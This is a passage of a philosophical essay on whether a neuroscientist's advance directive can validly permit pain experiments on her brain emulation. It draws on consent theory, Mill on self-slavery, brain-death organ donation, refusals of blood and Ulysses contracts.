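Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, doubts that we can rely on a board, and thinks the main danger to emulations is the power other people will have over them. Under the definition he uses, one person is extremely vulnerable to another if the other is the only source of something the first needs to flourish, and is free to withhold it. An emulation fits this definition well, because whoever controls the computer it runs on can erase, alter or copy it without its knowledge.

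An emulation would have an adult mind but might remain as dependent as a small child for its whole existence, and nobody could have asked for its consent beforehand. Airline passengers also depend on others for their lives, but they choose to do so and only for a few hours. Small children do not choose to be dependent, but they grow up.

Chomanski considers whether it is ever acceptable to create someone in this position. In the example, a genie offers Balthasar the chance to let a frozen embryo become a child who would otherwise never live. The genie will also implant a device that lets Balthasar change the child's personality or kill them by pressing a button. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for Balthasar to accept if everyone in his world always acts justly, but clearly not if people there enjoy cruelty. In our world, it depends on whether anything would reliably stop him from abusing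 the device.

In her directive, Mara tells the laboratory that it can delete the emulation or experiment on it freely, which makes the emulation more vulnerable. If the emulation is someone else, she has helped to impose that vulnerability on it.

Chomanski is sceptical of the obvious safeguards because the people who run them will be as imperfect as the scientists. Interest groups might take over a licensing system. He cites studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's well-being and says there is little solid evidence that review boards protect research subjects.

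He prefers competition. Emulations could earn money, pay companies to protect them, and switch companies if the protection was poor. They might also choose their citizenship, so governments would compete to treat them well in return for taxes.

This might work for emulations with jobs and bank accounts. Mara's emulation would have neither unless the laboratory allowed it, and if it tried to contact a protection company, the laboratory could roll it back to before it had the idea. It would need a legal right to leave before any company could compete for its business, and some authority would have to enforce that right.

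Chomanski's proposal for emulated animals, which cannot sign contracts, may suit this view better. Outsiders could sue on an emulation's behalf and keep part of the damages. He admits that this would give them a reason to hope for abuse as well as to look for it.

Somebody would still have to find out what was happening inside the computer. Bostrom and Shulman think society may need something like child protection services for digital minds, with the power to monitor privately owned machines. They suggest that a digital inspector could search a computer, report any crime, and then discard its memories of the search to protect the owner's privacy.

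### Whether the emulation would be glad to exist

Nobody can consent to being created, but some people can say afterwards whether they are glad they were. Bostrom and Shulman propose designing and treating digital minds that can judge their own creation so that they are likely to approve of it. Whether an emulation approves therefore depends partly on how the laboratory treats it after it wakes. An emulation with friends, interesting work and some control over its life might well be glad to exist, but one that wakes to repeated pain experiments probably would not be, even if it remembers why Mara thought the research worthwhile.

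A mind's approval of its own existence is not enough by itself, because its creators might have engineered that approval. Bostrom and Shulman therefore advise against creating minds that will probably be miserable, even if they would be glad to exist. A laboratory could get approval without rewriting Mara's values. It might start a hundred emulations in slightly different moods, ask each whether it was glad to exist, and keep only those that said yes, perhaps all sincerely.

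The laboratory might also argue that the emulation has no grounds for complaint, since it would never have existed without the research. In 1982 the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who accept $50,000 to have a child they would not otherwise have had and hand it over as a slave. The child's life may be worth living, and the child could have had no other. Most people still think that the couple act wrongly and that the owner has no right to keep the child.

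### Rights that nobody can sign away

Slavery also raises the question of whether Mara could accept everything in her directive even for herself. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society should generally leave people alone when their choices affect only themselves. He made an exception for selling oneself into slavery, because he thought freedom could not require anyone to be "free not to be free." He reasoned that we respect a person's choices because we value their liberty, and someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all his future liberty in a single choice.

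The emulation's position would be close to the one Mill described, because it could not leave the computer or stop the laboratory from starting it again. On his reasoning, Mara could not give up that much control even if the emulation were certainly her. But Mill objects to the loss of liberty rather than to pain, so he could consistently let her join a painful experiment that she was free to stop.

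One reply is that people own themselves and can therefore sell themselves, as they can anything else they own. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick said he believed a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery. On this view, Mill's exception is paternalistic because it stops competent adults from doing what they want with what they own. Other libertarians disagree. Murray Rothbard argued that people can sell their labour and property but cannot transfer their will, so a court should not hold someone to a contract of slavery once they change their mind.

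Self-ownership helps Mara only if the emulation is Mara. If it is another person, it owns itself, and she has no more right to sell or give it away than she has to sell her sister. Owning the scan would not change this, just as parents do not own a child even though it grew from their cells. She could have refused to let anyone run the scan, and she could have set conditions for the emulation's benefit. But if the emulation is someone else and can feel pain, she had no right to permit the pain research.

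## Whether consent holds when the belief behind it may be false

Mara signed because she was almost sure that the emulation would feel nothing. That belief causes trouble for her directive even if the emulation is Mara herself:

1. Either the emulation has experience or it does not.
2. If it does not, the pain research hurts nobody, and the laboratory needs no consent on the emulation's behalf.
3. If it does, the research hurts someone, and the laboratory needs that person's consent.
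4. Mara gave her consent on the premise that nobody would feel anything.
5. Consent does not permit an act if it rests on a false premise as important as this one.
6. So in neither case does Mara's signature help to justify the research.

Carruthers would reject step 2, because he thinks a being without experience can still be harmed. That would give the emulation more protection, so it would not help Mara defend her signature. To do that, she has to reject step 4 or step 5. She could say that she would have agreed even if the emulation could feel, that she knowingly took the risk of being wrong, or that her signature covers the experiments whatever she believed about them.

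### Lies and honest mistakes

Some false beliefs clearly invalidate consent. If a surgeon hides the fact that an operation will make a patient sterile, the patient's signature does not make the operation permissible. Philosophers disagree about why. The reason might be that the surgeon deceived the patient, or simply that what happened differed from what the patient agreed to. Nobody has lied to Mara, so whether her consent is valid may depend on which explanation is right.

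In *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), the philosopher Tom Dougherty argues that a person has not consented to an act if they are unaware of a deal-breaker, meaning a feature that would make them refuse the act, all things considered. In one example, Aisha wants to bring her Chihuahua into the flat of a man who loathes Chihuahuas. She tells him that it is a Great Dane, and he hands over his key. He has agreed to admit a dog, but he has not agreed to admit the Chihuahua. Dougherty thinks that we give up only the rights we intend to give up, and that our intentions have limits we never state. A man who agrees to a visiting dog has not agreed to a rabid one, even though he probably hasn't thought about rabies.

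If an emulation's ability to feel is a deal-breaker for Mara, this theory implies that she never consented to experiments on an emulation that feels, even if the laboratory was honest. Dougherty accepts a similar result in a case where nobody lies. Courtney lets Candace store antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty says that Courtney did not validly consent, but that Candace has a full excuse because she could not reasonably have known.

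In *Lies, Control, and Consent*, Bromwich and Millum (2018) think this theory is too demanding. If any unknown deal-breaker can invalidate consent, two people going home together after a first date would have to spend an hour questioning each other about their votes and their taste in television. The theory would also treat some regretted encounters as serious wrongs, since a man who hoped for a spiritual connection and found the night meaningless could say he had never consented. And it would let people make invalid consent valid by approving of the act later. Bromwich and Millum argue that a lie invalidates consent because the liar takes control of the other person's decision, much as someone making a threat does. Candace knew no more about the skis than Courtney did, so she did not control Courtney's decision, and Courtney's consent was valid.

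If the laboratory shares Mara's view of IIT and has told her everything it knows, her mistake resembles Courtney's. Her consent is then valid on Bromwich and Millum's account but not on Dougherty's. But if the laboratory has already ordered neuromorphic hardware and doesn't tell her, her consent may be invalid on both accounts.

Even if Dougherty is right, the laboratory would have a much weaker excuse than Candace. She had no reason to suspect the skis, while everyone in the field knows that most functionalists expect an accurate emulation to have feelings. Dougherty excuses only people who have taken all reasonable measures, and he blames those who take an excessive risk of acting without consent. Bromwich and Millum also accept a duty to check when there is a substantial chance that something has invalidated the consent. If a patient seems confused after a head injury, the doctor has to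 assess him before relying on his agreement to a risky treatment. The laboratory cannot assess the emulation in a comparable way.

Dougherty also distinguishes property from bodies. A fair law might let Candace keep the skis in the basement for a while after Courtney learns their history, because Candace has come to rely on the arrangement. But he thinks no acceptable law would let someone continue a bodily interaction after learning that the other person had not validly consented. If the laboratory came to believe halfway through a series of pain experiments that the emulation felt them, the money it had spent would not entitle it to finish.

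### "I would have agreed anyway"

A false belief does not invalidate consent if the person would still have consented knowing the truth. In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), Dougherty describes a patient whose nurse tells him that a doctor will pass a tube into his stomach to remove some cells. The patient insists that the tube is for taking photographs, as it was last time, but says he is happy with either procedure. His consent to the removal of cells is valid even though he is wrong about what will happen.

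Mara could have done the same by writing that she permitted the experiments whether or not the emulation could feel them. She did not, and her reasons for signing make it doubtful that she would have. She offered an emulation because she expected the studies to hurt nobody. To consent on behalf of a conscious emulation, she would have had to decide whether the benefit to patients justified its pain.

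Mara might still have consented if she had believed the emulation would feel pain. Some people would volunteer for a terrible week if it led to a cure for a disease that had killed someone they loved. If Mara is one of them and the emulation is Mara, her mistake about its experience doesn't undermine her consent. The laboratory would need good evidence that she would have accepted painful research, ideally in her own writing, and should not infer this from her enthusiasm for painless research.

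If the emulation is someone else, what Mara would have agreed to for herself is irrelevant. She also couldn't choose for it as a guardian would, because an accurate emulation can say for itself whether it consents.

### "I knew I might be wrong"

Unlike Courtney, Mara considered the possibility that spoils her consent, that someone would feel something, and put it at 5%. A patient who agrees to an operation with a 5% chance of nerve damage cannot say afterwards that he agreed only to a successful operation. On this defence, step 4 is wrong about her premise, which was that *probably* nobody would feel anything, and that may well have been true.

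People can accept a risk without fully understanding it. Dougherty considers a novice diver who does not know that water pressure rises with depth, and so seems unable to accept the dangers it brings. He replies that it can be enough to know that bad outcomes are possible, how likely they are and how bad they would be. But he thinks nobody can take responsibility for being completely unaware of a major risk. He gives the example of a medic who finds a refugee trapped under rubble. Moving her carries a 50% risk of paralysis, and engineers might soon free her safely, but she and the medic share no language. The medic gestures that he could pull her out, and she gives a thumbs-up. Dougherty says this is not valid consent, because she knows neither the danger nor the alternative.

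Mara knows far more than the refugee, but she gave little thought to being the one in pain, so she has hardly accepted a 5% chance of suffering herself. Her 5% also leaves out the chance that the laboratory will use hardware that could support experience even if integrated information theory (IIT) is true.

If the emulation is a different person from Mara, this defence fails, because she cannot accept a risk on someone else's behalf. Most of us impose small risks on others without asking, for example by driving to work, and we justify this by how small the risk is and how useful driving is. A laboratory could try to justify pain research in the same way, as scientists do when they argue that an animal probably cannot suffer. Its case would then depend on the evidence about emulations and the value of the research, and Mara's consent would not strengthen it.

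### One chance of a hundred victims

Suppose, for simplicity, that the laboratory uses conventional computers and that the emulation would feel pain if IIT were false. All 100 copies run on the same kind of machine, so if IIT is wrong about one of them, it is wrong about all of them. The 5% is therefore the chance that all the copies will feel pain, not the share of copies that will. The table compares Mara's situation with one in which each copy has an independent 5% chance of feeling pain.

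| Outcome | Separate 5% chance for each copy | One 5% chance shared by all copies |
|---|---|---|
| No copy feels pain | 0.6% | 95% |
| At least one copy feels pain | 99.4% | 5% |
| All 100 copies feel pain | Almost zero | 5% |
| Average number that feel pain | 5 | 5 |

If each copy's chance of being hurt were separate, the chance of hurting none of them would be 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 0.6%, so the laboratory would almost certainly hurt someone. Mara's laboratory will probably hurt nobody, but if it hurts one copy it will hurt them all. Insurers treat fires and floods differently for the same reason. A company that insures 100 houses scattered across a country can expect a few fires and plan for them, but if all the houses stand on one river bank, it can expect many years with few claims and then a flood that could ruin it.

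Suppose the laboratory runs ten hours of pain experiments on each copy. Mara is then accepting a 5% chance of a thousand hours of pain, or 50 hours on average. Someone who cares only about the average will see no difference between this and a case where five copies are certain to suffer for ten hours each. Someone who thinks we should take special care to avoid disasters will find Mara's version worse, and someone who mainly wants to avoid wronging anybody at all may find it better.

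Her limit of 100 copies therefore reduces how much suffering there could be but not how likely it is. Running one copy first as a trial would not help, because the emulation will report pain whether or not it feels any.

### "I agreed to the act, whatever my reasons"

Mara's remaining defence is to reject step 5. People consent to acts, and their reasons for consenting usually don't affect whether the consent is valid. If she lends a friend her car because she believes he is visiting his mother, and he goes to the beach instead, he has not stolen it.

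Millum and Bromwich's theory in *Informed Consent* (2021) seems to support her. They think people who give consent need to understand only three things: that they are giving it, how to give or refuse it, and what act they are agreeing to. People don't need to understand the act's risks. To show this, Millum and Bromwich compare two trials of a drug with four risks. In both trials, the researcher tells the volunteer about two of the risks and adds that there may be unknown ones. In the first trial, nobody knows of any others. In the second, the researcher knows about a third but doesn't mention it. The two volunteers understand exactly the same things, yet the first has clearly given valid consent and the second has not.

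If the emulation's suffering is an unknown risk of the experiments, Mara is in the position of the first volunteer and her consent stands. But the suffering may be part of the experiments themselves. "Stimulating the modelled pain pathways" and "hurting someone" could describe the same event, and Mara understood only the first description. Millum and Bromwich say the right description is the one that shows how consent changes the rights and duties of the people involved. Mara thought she was releasing data. She believed the emulation had no rights for her to give up, and did not see herself as freeing anybody from a duty not to hurt her. By their standard, she arguably did not understand what she was agreeing to.

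A real case from the 1940s suggests the same conclusion. Some doctors operated on patients using only curare, a drug that paralyses the muscles, because they believed it also made people unconscious. The patients lay still but afterwards complained that they had felt the surgery. In 1947 an anaesthetist, Scott Smith, let colleagues paralyse him with the purified drug and reported that he had been fully conscious throughout. The surgeons had not lied, and they had performed the operations the patients agreed to, but few people would say the patients had consented to feel the surgery.

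Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021) would describe such a case differently. In *Not What I Agreed To*, which is about deception, they argue that a victim's consent can be valid and yet not be consent to what happened. Conventions about language help determine what an agreement covers. This approach could go against Mara, because "research on pain" ordinarily means research on pain that somebody feels. A court that read her directive by ordinary usage might decide that it permitted such research, which she had thought impossible.

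Mara's directive can waive only her own claims, however a court interprets it, so this defence also fails if the emulation is someone else.

### Organ donors and the definition of death

Many people have already agreed to donate their organs on a disputed assumption about when a person has died. In 1981 a model law in the United States, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, defined death as the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. Under the second test, doctors can declare a patient dead while a ventilator moves the chest and the heart still beats on its own. Such patients are a major source of organs for transplant.

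The bioethicist Michael Nair-Collins, in *The Public's Right to Accurate and Transparent Information about Brain Death* (2018), argues that patients declared brain-dead are still biologically alive, so removing their vital organs kills them. He concludes that donors have not validly consented, since hardly anyone tells them this. He told FSU College of Medicine's *A matter of life and death* that the practice rests on a "crumbling moral and scientific foundation." He holds a minority position, and doctors who accept brain death can reply that a patient who has permanently lost consciousness and the ability to breathe is dead in every way that matters. DeCock and Feikles (2025), in *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis*, still regard whether these patients are really dead as the chief issue in the debate.

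*Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* (2018) raises a worry closer to Mara's, that some patients might keep an awareness the standard tests miss. It also reports that donor registration in the United States has changed its wording from "consent" to "authorization". The national transplant network defines an authorization as permission for a specific act and warns against confusing it with informed consent. That is reasonable if the donor is dead, but if the donor is alive, surgeons needed informed consent and did not get it. Donors therefore face the same dilemma as Mara.

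Courts have not required organ donors to understand much. In Ohio in 2013, the mother of a brain-dead young man objected to the removal of his organs. She argued that he had not understood what he was agreeing to when he registered as a donor on his driving licence. The court held that he had expressed a wish to donate and that only he could have withdrawn it.

Donors would probably want to know that people dispute whether brain death is death. In *Organ Donation Awareness among Family Members of ICU Patients* (2023), 52.2% of the relatives surveyed were not convinced that brain death is irreversible death. If organisations that register donors know this, they have reason to think that telling donors about the dispute could change some decisions. Telling them would largely solve the problem, because a donor who might still be alive on the operating table is certainly the person who signed.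 He could say, "Take my organs even if the critics are right," and would be deciding only for himself. Full disclosure would do less for Mara, because the emulation may not be her.

### Refusing blood

Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions because they believe that God forbids them. In many countries, doctors must respect a competent adult's refusal even if they think the belief behind it is false and expect the patient to die. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld an award of $20,000 to a woman whose doctor had given her blood while she was unconscious, although she carried a card refusing it. The blood may have saved her life. The judges did not consider whether her religious beliefs were true, so Mara might ask why anyone should examine her own beliefs about consciousness.

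One answer is that a refusal keeps a person's protection in place, while consent removes it. Dougherty thinks a refusal can therefore count even when the person understands too little to consent. If the trapped refugee had given a thumbs-down, the medic would have found it harder to justify moving her, even though her thumbs-up was not enough to permit it. A patient may also be too drunk to give valid consent to a nausea pill but sober enough that nobody may force him to swallow it.

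A refusal can still be invalid if it rests on bad information. In *Re T* (1992), the English Court of Appeal allowed doctors to transfuse a woman who had refused blood after time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. Her mother had pressured her, and hospital staff had misleadingly reassured her about the alternatives. So even though courts are very tolerant of unusual beliefs when they judge refusals, they also consider how the person came to decide.

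The more important difference is who is harmed if the belief is mistaken. If there is no divine law against transfusions, a Witness who dies after refusing one has lost his own life by following his own standards. Courts regularly let doctors give blood to a young child who would otherwise die, even when the child's Witness parents refuse it. A judge can do this without deciding that the parents' religion is false, because the child has not chosen to die for it. Likewise, a surgeon who was a Witness could not withhold blood from patients of other faiths, however sincere he was.

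If the emulation is someone else, Mara's directive is like the surgeon's decision. We can respect her belief in IIT by letting her live by it. For example, she may decline to be emulated because she believes it would not save her, or leave her emulation nothing in her will. But respecting her belief does not require hurting a being that would suffer if she were wrong, so a laboratory can turn down her offer without first refuting IIT.

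### What the laboratory should tell Mara

Millum and Bromwich offer a test for what researchers have to disclose. They should tell a volunteer anything they know, have reason to think relevant to the decision, and judge that the volunteer would reasonably expect to hear. For Mara, an information sheet might say:

- Scientists disagree about whether your emulation will feel anything. Experiments on living brains have not settled this and may never do so.
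- The emulation will remember signing this form. It will probably beg us to stop, and we will not be able to tell from what it says whether it is in pain.
- If one copy can feel, the others on the same hardware almost certainly can too. Your limit on copies does not make suffering less likely.
- Here is the hardware we intend to use. On some other designs, your own theory might imply that the emulation feels.
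- Philosophers disagree about whether the emulation will be you. If it is, you will feel whatever it feels. If it is not, you may have no right to agree on its behalf.
- We can start again from your original scan as often as we like, and the new emulation will not remember the earlier sessions.
- Here is who pays for this research, what we stand to gain from it, and how else we could study the same questions.

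Mara may not take in what this sheet says. Millum and Bromwich cite a study of American cancer patients in clinical trials that found 29% wrongly believed their treatment had already been proven the best for their disease, and another 40% were unsure. Mara would do better on a factual quiz because she is a neuroscientist, but she might read every warning as being about other people's theories.

The laboratory should therefore describe one planned session in detail, including how long it lasts and what a living person would feel, and then ask, "Would you sign if it could feel this?" She should answer first assuming that she will be the one in pain, and then assuming that a stranger will. The question matters even if she expects the emulation to feel nothing, because she allows a 5% chance that it will, and the laboratory needs to know what she wants in that case.

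If she would neither accept the pain for herself nor impose it on a stranger, she has to state in the directive that she does not consent if the emulation can feel. If she would accept the pain for herself but not impose it on a stranger, her consent is valid only if the emulation is her. If she would impose it on a stranger, the laboratory learns something about her character but gets no permission it can use.

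### A clause that depends on experience

Mara's likeliest answer is no, and she can write it into the directive. Dougherty's flat owner would have done the same by saying, "You may bring in your dog as long as it isn't a Chihuahua." Her clause might read:

> I permit these experiments only if the emulation has no experience of any kind, whichever theory of consciousness is true. The laboratory may begin an experiment only after an independent panel has found that the chance of experience on the hardware to be used is below 1 in 1,000. If the panel cannot agree, the laboratory must not begin. If the panel later finds that the chance has risen above this limit, the laboratory must stop at once.

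The first sentence refers to experience rather than to IIT. If it permitted experiments on any emulation that IIT classes as unconscious, the laboratory could comply while the emulation suffered. But nobody can directly observe whether an emulation has experiences, so the laboratory needs the panel's estimate to judge whether the permission applies. If the estimate is favourable and the emulation suffers anyway, Mara has not consented, though the laboratory might have an excuse.

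If the panel agreed with Mara's 5% estimate, the clause would stop the pain research immediately, because 5% is fifty times the limit of 1 in 1,000. She could raise the limit to 1 in 10, but then she would have to explain why she accepts such a high chance of something she has called a deal-breaker. A thousand hours of experiments would involve 50 hours of pain on average at a 5% chance, and one hour at 1 in 1,000. She can't calculate which limit is right, because that depends on how much the research is worth and how bad the pain would be.

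Unlike Mara's original permission, this clause does not depend on who the emulation is. If the emulation is not conscious, the clause is a condition on how the laboratory may use her data. If the emulation is Mara, the clause protects her own future. If the emulation is someone else, Mara can still refuse to help the laboratory hurt them, because she needs no authority over them to do so.

### Who decides whether the condition is met

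The laboratory should not decide this question, because it wants to run the experiments. No one can settle it from the emulation's own testimony either, for the reason given on the information sheet.

That leaves outsiders, and the choice of outsiders could decide the result in advance. A panel of IIT's supporters would probably soon conclude that a conventional computer isn't conscious, while a panel of functionalists might never conclude that. A mixed panel would often disagree, so the clause has to specify what happens then. Members should also have to state how likely they think each theory is and what it implies about the machine, so that the signer's family or a court could see how the panel reached its final figure.

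A legislature could set a standard instead, as American states did for death. Clinton (2025), in *Defining Death Anew*, argues that the drafters of the 1981 Act gave up some conceptual clarity to make it acceptable everywhere. According to *Prioritization of Ethical Themes When Surrogates Object to Technology Removal* (2025), a recent attempt to revise the wording failed for lack of consensus. A law that protected every "conscious" emulation might also pass easily because its wording is unclear, and leave judges with Mara's original question.

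Some proposals give more of the decision to the people it affects. Muramoto (2016), in *Informed consent for the diagnosis of brain death*, argues that doctors should ask for consent before they test for brain death, so that families can make the main decisions before a diagnosis rules them out. New Jersey already lets people with a religious objection opt out of being declared dead on the basis of brain death (*An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death*, 2025). Doctors must then wait until the patient's heart and breathing have stopped before declaring death.

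New Jersey's exception lets people ask doctors to treat them as alive for longer than the general standard requires, but not to treat them as dead sooner. A law on emulations could similarly let a signer demand that the laboratory treat her emulation as conscious, whatever the panel concludes, but give no effect to an instruction to treat it as unconscious.

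## Whether the emulation can revoke the consent

The laboratory starts Mara's emulation for the first time. Before any experiment begins, the emulation says that it remembers signing the directive, has thought again, and wants no part in the pain research. If it has experiences, its refusal seems to count whoever it is:

1. Either the emulation is Mara or it is someone else.
2. If it is Mara, she is a competent adult who has changed her mind about research on herself, as any volunteer may.
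3. If it is someone else, it never agreed to the research, and Mara could not agree for it.
4. So in both cases the laboratory lacks the consent it needs.

In the second case there is, strictly speaking, nothing to revoke, and the emulation only has to say no. The laboratory can therefore respect the refusal without solving the problem of personal identity. To resist this argument, the laboratory would have to show that Mara could bind herself in advance, or that the emulation took on her obligations when it woke.

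### Tying oneself to the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast so that he can't get free, even if he begs them to release him. A Ulysses contract, named after him, is an advance instruction to override one's own later refusal.

Psychiatry already uses a form of binding advance consent. A man with bipolar disorder may know that when he is manic he will spend his savings and refuse treatment. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that while such a patient is well, he can agree with his treatment team to involuntary admission and treatment in a later crisis. He cannot revoke the agreement in the circumstances he wrote it for. Dutch law explicitly provides for these agreements.

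Mara's directive permits experiments but does not tell the laboratory to ignore objections. If it did, the laboratory could say that she foresaw the emulation's pleas and chose to discount them, as Ulysses did.

According to *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, psychiatrists worry most about how to be sure that the patient's capacity is impaired when they enforce one of these contracts. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* proposes a model in which enforcement depends entirely on a capacity assessment, informed partly by the patient's own directive. An accurate emulation would pass that assessment, so the laboratory could not enforce Mara's instruction under this model.

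*Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes Ulysses contracts that go further, because doctors would usually enforce them even though the patient is most likely legally competent at the time. But these contracts are still meant to benefit the patient. Ulysses would have wasted away on the Sirens' island if his crew had untied him, whereas an emulation that leaves a pain experiment is better off.

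The laboratory might reply that pain is like the Sirens' song, because almost anyone in severe pain will ask for it to stop, whatever they value. A woman who plans to give birth without an epidural may tell her midwife to ignore her if she asks for one. That reply does not apply to a refusal the emulation makes calmly, before the first session. It has more force once a session has started, but the emulation can make its own arrangement for that. After trying the pain briefly, it might say, "Carry on for thirty seconds even if I ask you to stop." It would be accepting a short, known experience for itself, whereas Mara signed decades earlier, when she expected nobody to feel anything.

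### A contract the emulation never signed

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, consider whom researchers should upload first and imagine an emulation that stops working on its project because it no longer sees value in it. They ask whether the emulation would be legally responsible for a contract "that it had no part in signing", and whether the researchers could ethically terminate it. They leave both questions open.

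If the emulation is a different person from Mara, her contract with the laboratory fairly clearly does not bind it. Two people usually cannot impose a duty on a third by agreeing between themselves. Mara and the laboratory could not commit the emulation to pain research, just as they could not commit her brother to it.

If the emulation is Mara, then it signed the consent, and people are normally bound by a promise even if they change their minds. But courts are very reluctant to force people to perform personal services. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), a singer promised to perform only at one London theatre, then accepted a better offer from another. The court barred her from singing for the rival but said it could not make her sing for the first. By the same reasoning, a court would not order the emulation to undergo the experiments, though the laboratory might recover some of what it spent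 preserving Mara's brain.

Deleting emulations that refuse would also undermine the agreement of those that consent. If an emulation knows it will be deleted for refusing, its agreement is no more voluntary than that of a prisoner threatened with execution.

### Leaving a study without losing everything

Research ethics protects volunteers more strongly than contract law does. Paragraph 26 of the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), a statement of ethical principles for medical research, gives participants the right to withdraw their consent at any time without reprisal. A volunteer who signed up for ten sessions can leave during the second without giving a reason.

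Feygin and colleagues suggest that the Declaration would arguably cover research on an emulation, because it applies to identifiable human data as well as to people. But if the emulation counts only as Mara's data, then Mara is the participant, and the right to withdraw belongs to her, though she has died. The emulation has that right only if the laboratory treats it as a participant.

A similar problem has arisen with brain-computer interfaces, implants that read brain activity, for example to let a paralysed person move a robotic arm. Trial participants may sign a form saying that surgeons will remove the implant when the study ends, and then come to depend on it. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) cites a woman known as Patient R, whose implant warned her of epileptic seizures. After surgeons removed it against her wishes, she described losing a part of herself. One of nine users in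 an interview study recalled that she had stopped talking about moving the robotic arm and begun to say, "I moved my arm."

Zhao and Lin distinguish between whether the patient's consent was valid when she signed and whether it still has authority after she has lived with the implant. She may have been fully informed and free to refuse, yet unable to know what losing the implant would be like. They argue that if she has capacity when she later refuses to have it removed, her earlier agreement to its removal should not automatically override that refusal.

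Part of Zhao and Lin's argument applies poorly to Mara because it relies on months of use changing how the patient experiences her own actions, and an emulation in its first minute has hardly changed. But they also answer the objection that an advance directive could bind the patient. They reply that doctors do not ordinarily hold a competent patient to an earlier directive, and that a new preference is not in itself a sign of reduced autonomy. This reply does not depend on gradual change, so it applies to the emulation from the start. Zhao and Lin give the patient's later preference substantial weight but not the final say, partly because keeping an implant can be medically dangerous. The laboratory would rarely have a comparable reason to continue a pain experiment, since stopping it puts nobody in danger.

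They also want researchers to let patients leave a study without having the device removed. *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* similarly says that participants who withdraw may ask for removal or refuse it. An emulation likewise needs to be able to leave the research without being deleted. Otherwise it has to choose between pain and ending its existence, and many emulations would choose pain.

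### If the signer is still alive

Suppose again that the scanner left Mara unharmed. A week after the emulation starts, she regrets the arrangement and tells the laboratory to shut the emulation down.

A person should be able to revoke consent to a model of her mind if the model is ordinary software. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) recommends this for AI systems that model a particular person's mind, and adds that people should be able to have a model retired when they no longer want it. Retiring one of the study's examples, a twin that drafts messages for its user, is like closing an account, but shutting down an emulation that has experiences may be killing someone.

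Feygin and colleagues cite the Human Genome Project as a warning, because its donors could not withdraw their genetic sequences from a public database. They ask whether a person could retract what they uploaded once the emulation runs as a separate individual. They also note that a donor could regret the upload but be unable to have the emulation switched off, because ethical rules protect it. They propose that candidates live with the research team for a long period before the scan, partly so that those with doubts can drop out.

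*Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025), which discusses digital duplicates of Holocaust survivors, asks whether people can revoke consent to a duplicate, or whether such consent is impossible, as consent to slavery is. For Mara, the answer depends on what she wants to withdraw. She can forbid the laboratory to start new copies from her scan, because no one dies if the scan is never run. She can also withdraw permission for others to question the emulation about her private life. She can withdraw her support for the pain research too, and if the emulation never agreed to that research, the laboratory should stop it.

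Mara cannot order the deletion of an emulation that may be conscious and wants to continue. If it wants to volunteer for the research after she has withdrawn, it would be consenting to pain that it, rather than Mara, would feel. The laboratory would still need her agreement to publish anything private from the sessions. Before the first run, Mara can prevent all of this by withdrawing everything, so the laboratory should ask her again on the day it plans to begin.

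### What an IIT believer might say on waking

Mara's emulation wakes with her belief in IIT, but these three claims cannot all be true:

- The emulation has experience.
- IIT is correct.
- The emulation runs on a conventional digital computer.

The emulation might say that it feels, and conclude that IIT is wrong or that it cannot be running on a digital computer. Or it might accept both IIT and the laboratory's account of the hardware, and conclude that it has no experience and the work may therefore go on.

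Suppose the emulation does feel, and knows it. It remembers giving IIT a 95% chance of being right. Assume it also accepts the invented one-in-five chance, used earlier, that the laboratory would choose hardware on which it could feel according to IIT, and that it would certainly feel if IIT were false. Before waking, it would have put the chance that IIT is true and it feels at 19%, and the chance that IIT is false and it feels at 5%. Now that it knows it feels, only those two possibilities remain, and the chance that IIT is right and the hardware is unusual becomes 19/24, or about 79%. It therefore has more reason to think the hardware is unusual than to think IIT is false. If the laboratory then proves that the machine is a conventional computer, the emulation has to give up IIT.

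According to integrated information theory (IIT), whether an emulation has experience does not depend on the computations that produce its words, so an emulation without experience would do the same arithmetic and give the same answers as one that has it.

The emulation's reports therefore give an outside observer who accepts IIT almost no evidence about whether it has experiences. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. If an accurate emulation would say "I feel" whether or not it felt anything, an observer who put the chance of experience at 5% before hearing this should still put it at 5% afterwards.

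Functionalists take the emulation's words seriously because of the processes that produce them. Mara's reports of pain were reliable because they came from the processes that, on a functionalist view, made up her pain. An accurate emulation has the same processes, so its reports are reliable too. A recording of her saying "I'm in pain" lacks those processes, so it is not a reliable report. Even for a functionalist, then, the words mainly help to confirm that the emulation works. As Kent points out, inferring that a working emulation is conscious requires a functionalist view of consciousness.

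The laboratory hopes for the third reply, that the work may go on, but this is also the hardest reply for the emulation to maintain. When Mara burned her hand, she knew it hurt without consulting a theory. The emulation has inherited the mechanisms that made her cry out, and it would have to trust IIT over everything those mechanisms led it to say. It might manage this while calm but give up ten seconds into an experiment.

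If the emulation agrees, its agreement is weak independent evidence that it feels nothing, because a faithful copy repeats the original's opinions. Hearing 100 copies endorse IIT would add almost nothing, just as buying several copies of the morning paper, in Wittgenstein's example, doesn't confirm what it says. The practitioner whom McKenzie and colleagues quote on enthusiasm for uploading says that someone with philosophical reservations would probably be distressed to find themselves running as an emulation, unless they had already made peace with the idea, as Mara had before she died.

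The emulation's agreement might still count as consent, depending on its reason. If it agrees because it believes it feels nothing, but it does feel, it repeats Mara's original mistake, and the dilemma about her false belief applies to it as well. If it agrees because it still wants to help those patients despite the pain, its consent is much better, because it does not depend on IIT.

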